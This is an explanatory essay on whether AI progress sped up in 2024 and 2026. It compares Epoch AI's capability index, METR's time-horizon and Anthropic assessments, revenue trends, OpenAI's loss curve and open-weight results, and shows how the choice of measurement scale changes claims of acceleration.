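The choice of weights would matter little in practice if every reasonable measure showed AI speeding up at the same time and by the same amount. Most measures show a speed-up at some point since 2024, but they differ on when it happened, how large it was and which companies it affected. In 2026 they also differed on whether a new speed-up had begun.

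### The speed-up of 2024

The best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI, which reports both figures, regards them as consistent. Both measures sped up, but the ECI score sped up more. With these figures, each doubling of the time horizon came with about 36% more ECI points after both accelerations than before them.

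Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the ECI and one month before the change in time horizons. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since their release, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Even on a single index, then, the measured rate of progress depends on which dates and models an analyst compares.

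Epoch AI also tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures. The ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of maths results all accelerated. An index built from WeirdML V2 did not, and a single straight line fitted it best. On that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML has a shallow slope in the ECI and therefore little weight, so the ECI could accelerate even if WeirdML results did not.

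The ECI and time horizons both show AI progress speeding up, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a shared artefact could explain both speed-ups. Once models can reason at length, people write tests that reward long reasoning, and developers train models on similar tasks. Both measures rely heavily on software and other work that a program can mark, so they would show the same acceleration even if progress on most other tasks had not sped up.

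The simplest version of this objection is that a point on the ECI became easier to gain somewhere above 130. If that were the whole explanation, every company's scores should have sped up on reaching that part of the scale. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, found that they did not. The 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025. The ECI figures that Epoch AI published with its 2024 finding allow a rough check:

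| | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (118.6) to GPT-4o (128.3) | 4.5 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (150.0) | 17.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (119.2) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 11.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) | 13.9 |

Both companies' scores rose through the same range, but only OpenAI's pace changed much. The early scores are uncertain (GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122), but noise probably doesn't explain all of a difference this large. A flaw in the scale alone is also unlikely to explain it, because it would have affected both companies. The tests could still have favoured the skills that OpenAI developed first.

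The growth rate of time horizons also held up in a separate check. METR treats the human time for each task as known, though some tasks had few or no successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

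The growth rate is steadier because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it cancels out. The error would not cancel if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic gave METR data on unreleased models and access to staff for about 15 interviews. In the conclusions, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

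The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR takes this to mean that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. Interviews and staff surveys are also consistent with a doubling of the rate, although METR finds them hard to interpret. The overall estimate has a wider range than the AECI interval because it is a judgement about all the evidence. The AECI interval accounts for scatter in the scores, but not for the possibility that a one-point gain represents a different amount of progress at 170 than at 140.

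The estimate depends partly on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, a reader could reasonably see little change apart from a one-time jump with the new Claude Mythos model family.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a combination also fits well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. These readings lead to different forecasts. Suppose an index that used to rise 15 points a year rises 29 points in the latest year. If the whole change is a faster pace, a forecaster should expect about 29 more points next year. If 10 of the points came from a one-time move to a larger kind of model, the forecast should be 19.

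*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, treats a one-time jump as a serious possibility. Leaked information suggests that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If so, progress could slow once growth in computing power returns to its trend. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for the benchmarks it runs internally, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones.

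METR's restriction to well-specified tasks matters as much as the interval. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR acknowledged that it could be overstating its findings if the speed-up is limited to such tasks. Suppose well-specified work and work that calls for judgement used to improve at the same rate, and only the rate for well-specified work has doubled. Weighting them equally would give a 1.5-fold speed-up, and giving well-specified work 20% of the weight would give a 1.2-fold one.

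Outsiders can't check most of the assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

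METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it, and Anthropic's roughly doubled about a year later.

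Under this explanation, METR's figure for Anthropic still holds, but the industry's best score has not sped up twice to reach four times its original pace. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, and each led the field after its own speed-up. Public data can't settle the cause because much of the evidence is in the redacted parts of METR's report.

### Revenue and the changing leader

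Revenue, the most direct measure of demand, also appears to be accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total kept rising. This is enough to make the total accelerate even if neither company does. Suppose one company starts with revenue of $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows 10-fold:

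| | First company | Second company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | |
| After one year | $35 billion | $10 billion | $45 billion | 4.1-fold |
| After two years | $123 billion | $100 billion | $223 billion | 4.9-fold |
| After three years | $429 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,429 billion | 6.4-fold |

Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing 10-fold once it makes up most of AI revenue. If it can, total AI revenue will be on a faster growth trend. That would be a real change for the economy, but it wouldn't show that AI technology had begun to improve faster.

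### The bend in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's loss curve shows a much larger acceleration than any benchmark index. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had published, leaving out its latest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other fitting methods give increases between 4-fold and 10-fold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

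Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break at that time, although METR notes that one might expect a similar break, since base-model loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. In 2026 a reader could conclude from OpenAI's base-model loss that progress had suddenly become several times faster, or from the indices that it had continued much as before.

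One possible explanation is a fault in the loss data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi), Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that the held-out data set is small, and it may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into fewer tokens, the switch would have raised the loss per token, made progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerated the later bend. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but does not rule it out.

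Another possibility is that the earlier period was unusually slow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks the company then scaled up quickly using computing power it had built up in the meantime.

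A delay like this could produce a sharp bend without any change in the underlying pace of research. Suppose research lowers the achievable loss by a steady 0.05 a year, but no finished model uses the first two years of results until the third year. The measured loss would stay flat for two years and then fall by 0.15 in the third. Extrapolating from the third year alone would greatly overestimate future progress.

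Anthropic's loss curve gives this account some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different data sets, so we can't compare the size of their gains directly.

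On December 5, 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a different explanation, under which the loss curve and the indices would both be right. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason longer before answering. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, as Kaplan's models with equal loss show. The ECI and the MCI count both kinds of gain because they let models use output tokens flexibly, and METR thinks the balance between the two kinds has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

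Suppose an index rises 14 points in one year, with 2 points from better base models and 12 from better use of tokens. The next year, 8 points come from better base models and 6 from better use of tokens. The gain from better base models quadruples, but the index rises 14 points in both years.

The weakness of this explanation is that it requires one kind of progress to slow by about as much as the other speeds up. This might happen if a company moved its researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. But METR calls the idea only a possible explanation, in a type of note that gets less review than its research reports.

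Evaluators could test METR's claim by giving every model the same small number of output tokens. If the claim is right, scores under this limit should have risen slowly in 2024 and 2025 and faster in 2026. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up in 2024, which slightly supports the claim, although that benchmark limits attempts and tools as well as tokens.

### Progress at a fixed loss

A study of open-weight models estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion adjustable values. Ivanov measured each base model's loss in a way that does not depend on its tokenizer and fitted a formula of this form:

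ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain in ECI points between models whose base models have the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over the whole period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If the leading models follow the same formula, lower loss accounts for the remaining 6.4 points a year.

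The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Ivanov also calculated loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous data), and the choice of mixture hardly changed the result. This is some evidence against another of Ord's concerns, that loss on code exaggerates recent progress because developers now train more on code. But the evidence comes from open-weight models, and the dispute is about OpenAI's data.

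If the estimate carried over to the leading closed models, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure the estimate would carry over, especially if a cap left other kinds of training as the only way to improve. Developers might then put more effort into that training and progress faster, or they might run out of gains from the same base models.

The share has also varied a lot over time. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 came from outside pretraining, but since February 2026 its loss has been falling quickly. The 52% is therefore an average for one group of models over 18 months, and a forecaster would need a reason to expect it to hold.

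### What stretching a scale changes

Two people can agree on how all models rank and still disagree about whether progress has sped up. Suppose the time horizon of lab A's models doubles every six months, and lab B reaches each of A's levels six months later. We can measure the same models by their horizon in hours, by the number of doublings since a one-hour horizon, or by their scores on a test that they gradually saturate, where models with the same horizon always get the same score.

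| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 | Gain in first year | Gain in second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 3 | 12 |
| Lab A, doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Lab A, test score | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 40 points | 15 points |
| Lab B, hours | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Lab B, doublings | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
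| Lab B, test score | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 35 points | 30 points |

Measured in hours, A progressed four times as fast in the second year as in the first. Its pace was the same in both years when measured in doublings, and fell by more than half on the test. The models rank in the same order on all three scales.

Practical importance doesn't determine which scale to use. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways that take people longer to fix.

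Lab B trails lab A by six months on all three scales. We find the lag by checking when A had a model as good as B's latest, and stretching the scale changes both models' scores in the same way. The gap between the labs' scores at month 24, however, is 8 hours, one doubling or 5 test points, depending on the scale.

A change in the lag doesn't depend on the units either. If lab B reached lab A's old level after six months last year and needs nine months now, B is progressing more slowly relative to A. We can't tell from the lag alone whether both labs are speeding up. The lag is also less exact when B's model ranks between two of A's. If A released those two four months apart, the ranking only narrows the lag to a four-month range.

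Some claims express a gain as months of earlier progress. Unlike measuring a lag, this requires extending a trend line beyond the data. Suppose lab A instead releases a model with a 16-hour horizon at month 14. On the doublings scale, a straight line through A's first year would reach 16 hours at month 24, so A made 12 months of progress in two. On the hours scale, a straight line rises by 3 hours a year and would take four years to add the same 12 hours, so A made four years of progress in two months.

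### Which published claims survive

The claims about actual models depend on their scales in the same way:

| Published claim | What it compares | Effect of stretching the scale |
|---|---|---|
| The best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 | Gains at different levels of the scale | The speed-up can grow, vanish or reverse |
| Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast | Gains at different levels of the scale | The speed-up can grow, vanish or reverse |
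| Anthropic made about two years of earlier progress in one | A gain and an earlier trend | The number of years changes |
| Claude Mythos Preview brought over eight months of progress in two | A gain and an earlier trend | The number of months changes |
| Open-weight models improve 52% as fast at a fixed loss | Two rates over nearly the same part of the scale | The percentage changes little |
| Chinese models are months behind US ones | The dates when two groups reached the same level | None |
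| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has about the same loss as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model | Two models on the same test | None |

Stretching the scale should change Ivanov's 52% fairly little, because it multiplies both rates by about the same factor wherever the models have similar scores. The claim that OpenAI's loss has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026 as before compares gains at different levels of loss. Stretching the scale can therefore change the factor of seven, though it can't remove a sudden bend in the trend.

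Suppose lab A's horizon doubles every six months until month 12 and every three months after that. The horizon is about 4 hours both just before and just after month 12, so on any smooth scale a given small increase in the horizon is the same size on both sides of the change. Every smooth scale will therefore show the pace doubling at that moment. Analysts of real models have only a few releases on each side and estimate the slopes from models that are far apart, so the choice of scale still affects their estimates.

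This also helps to explain the disagreement of 2026. If loss and the ECI measured the same ability in different units, a sudden bend in one would appear in the other. The ECI shows no bend in early 2026, so different units probably don't explain the disagreement. Either one of the series contains an error, or the two measure different mixtures of abilities, as METR's hypothesis about output tokens implies. If they measure different mixtures, how much AI sped up in 2026 depends on how much weight someone gives to a better base model compared with better use of it.

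Lags are useful for policy because a lead in months bears directly on how long a pause could last. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that general benchmarks always put China months behind, but that nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. A lead in months also stays the same if researchers replace ECI points with time horizons that rank the models the same way.

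The lag between two labs depends on which tasks are tested. If lab B is three months behind lab A at coding and a year behind at legal work, an index made mostly of coding tests would put the lag near three months, which would be the wrong figure for a government worried about legal work. Reporting a lag removes the need to choose a unit, but somebody still has to choose the tests used to judge when one model has caught up with another.
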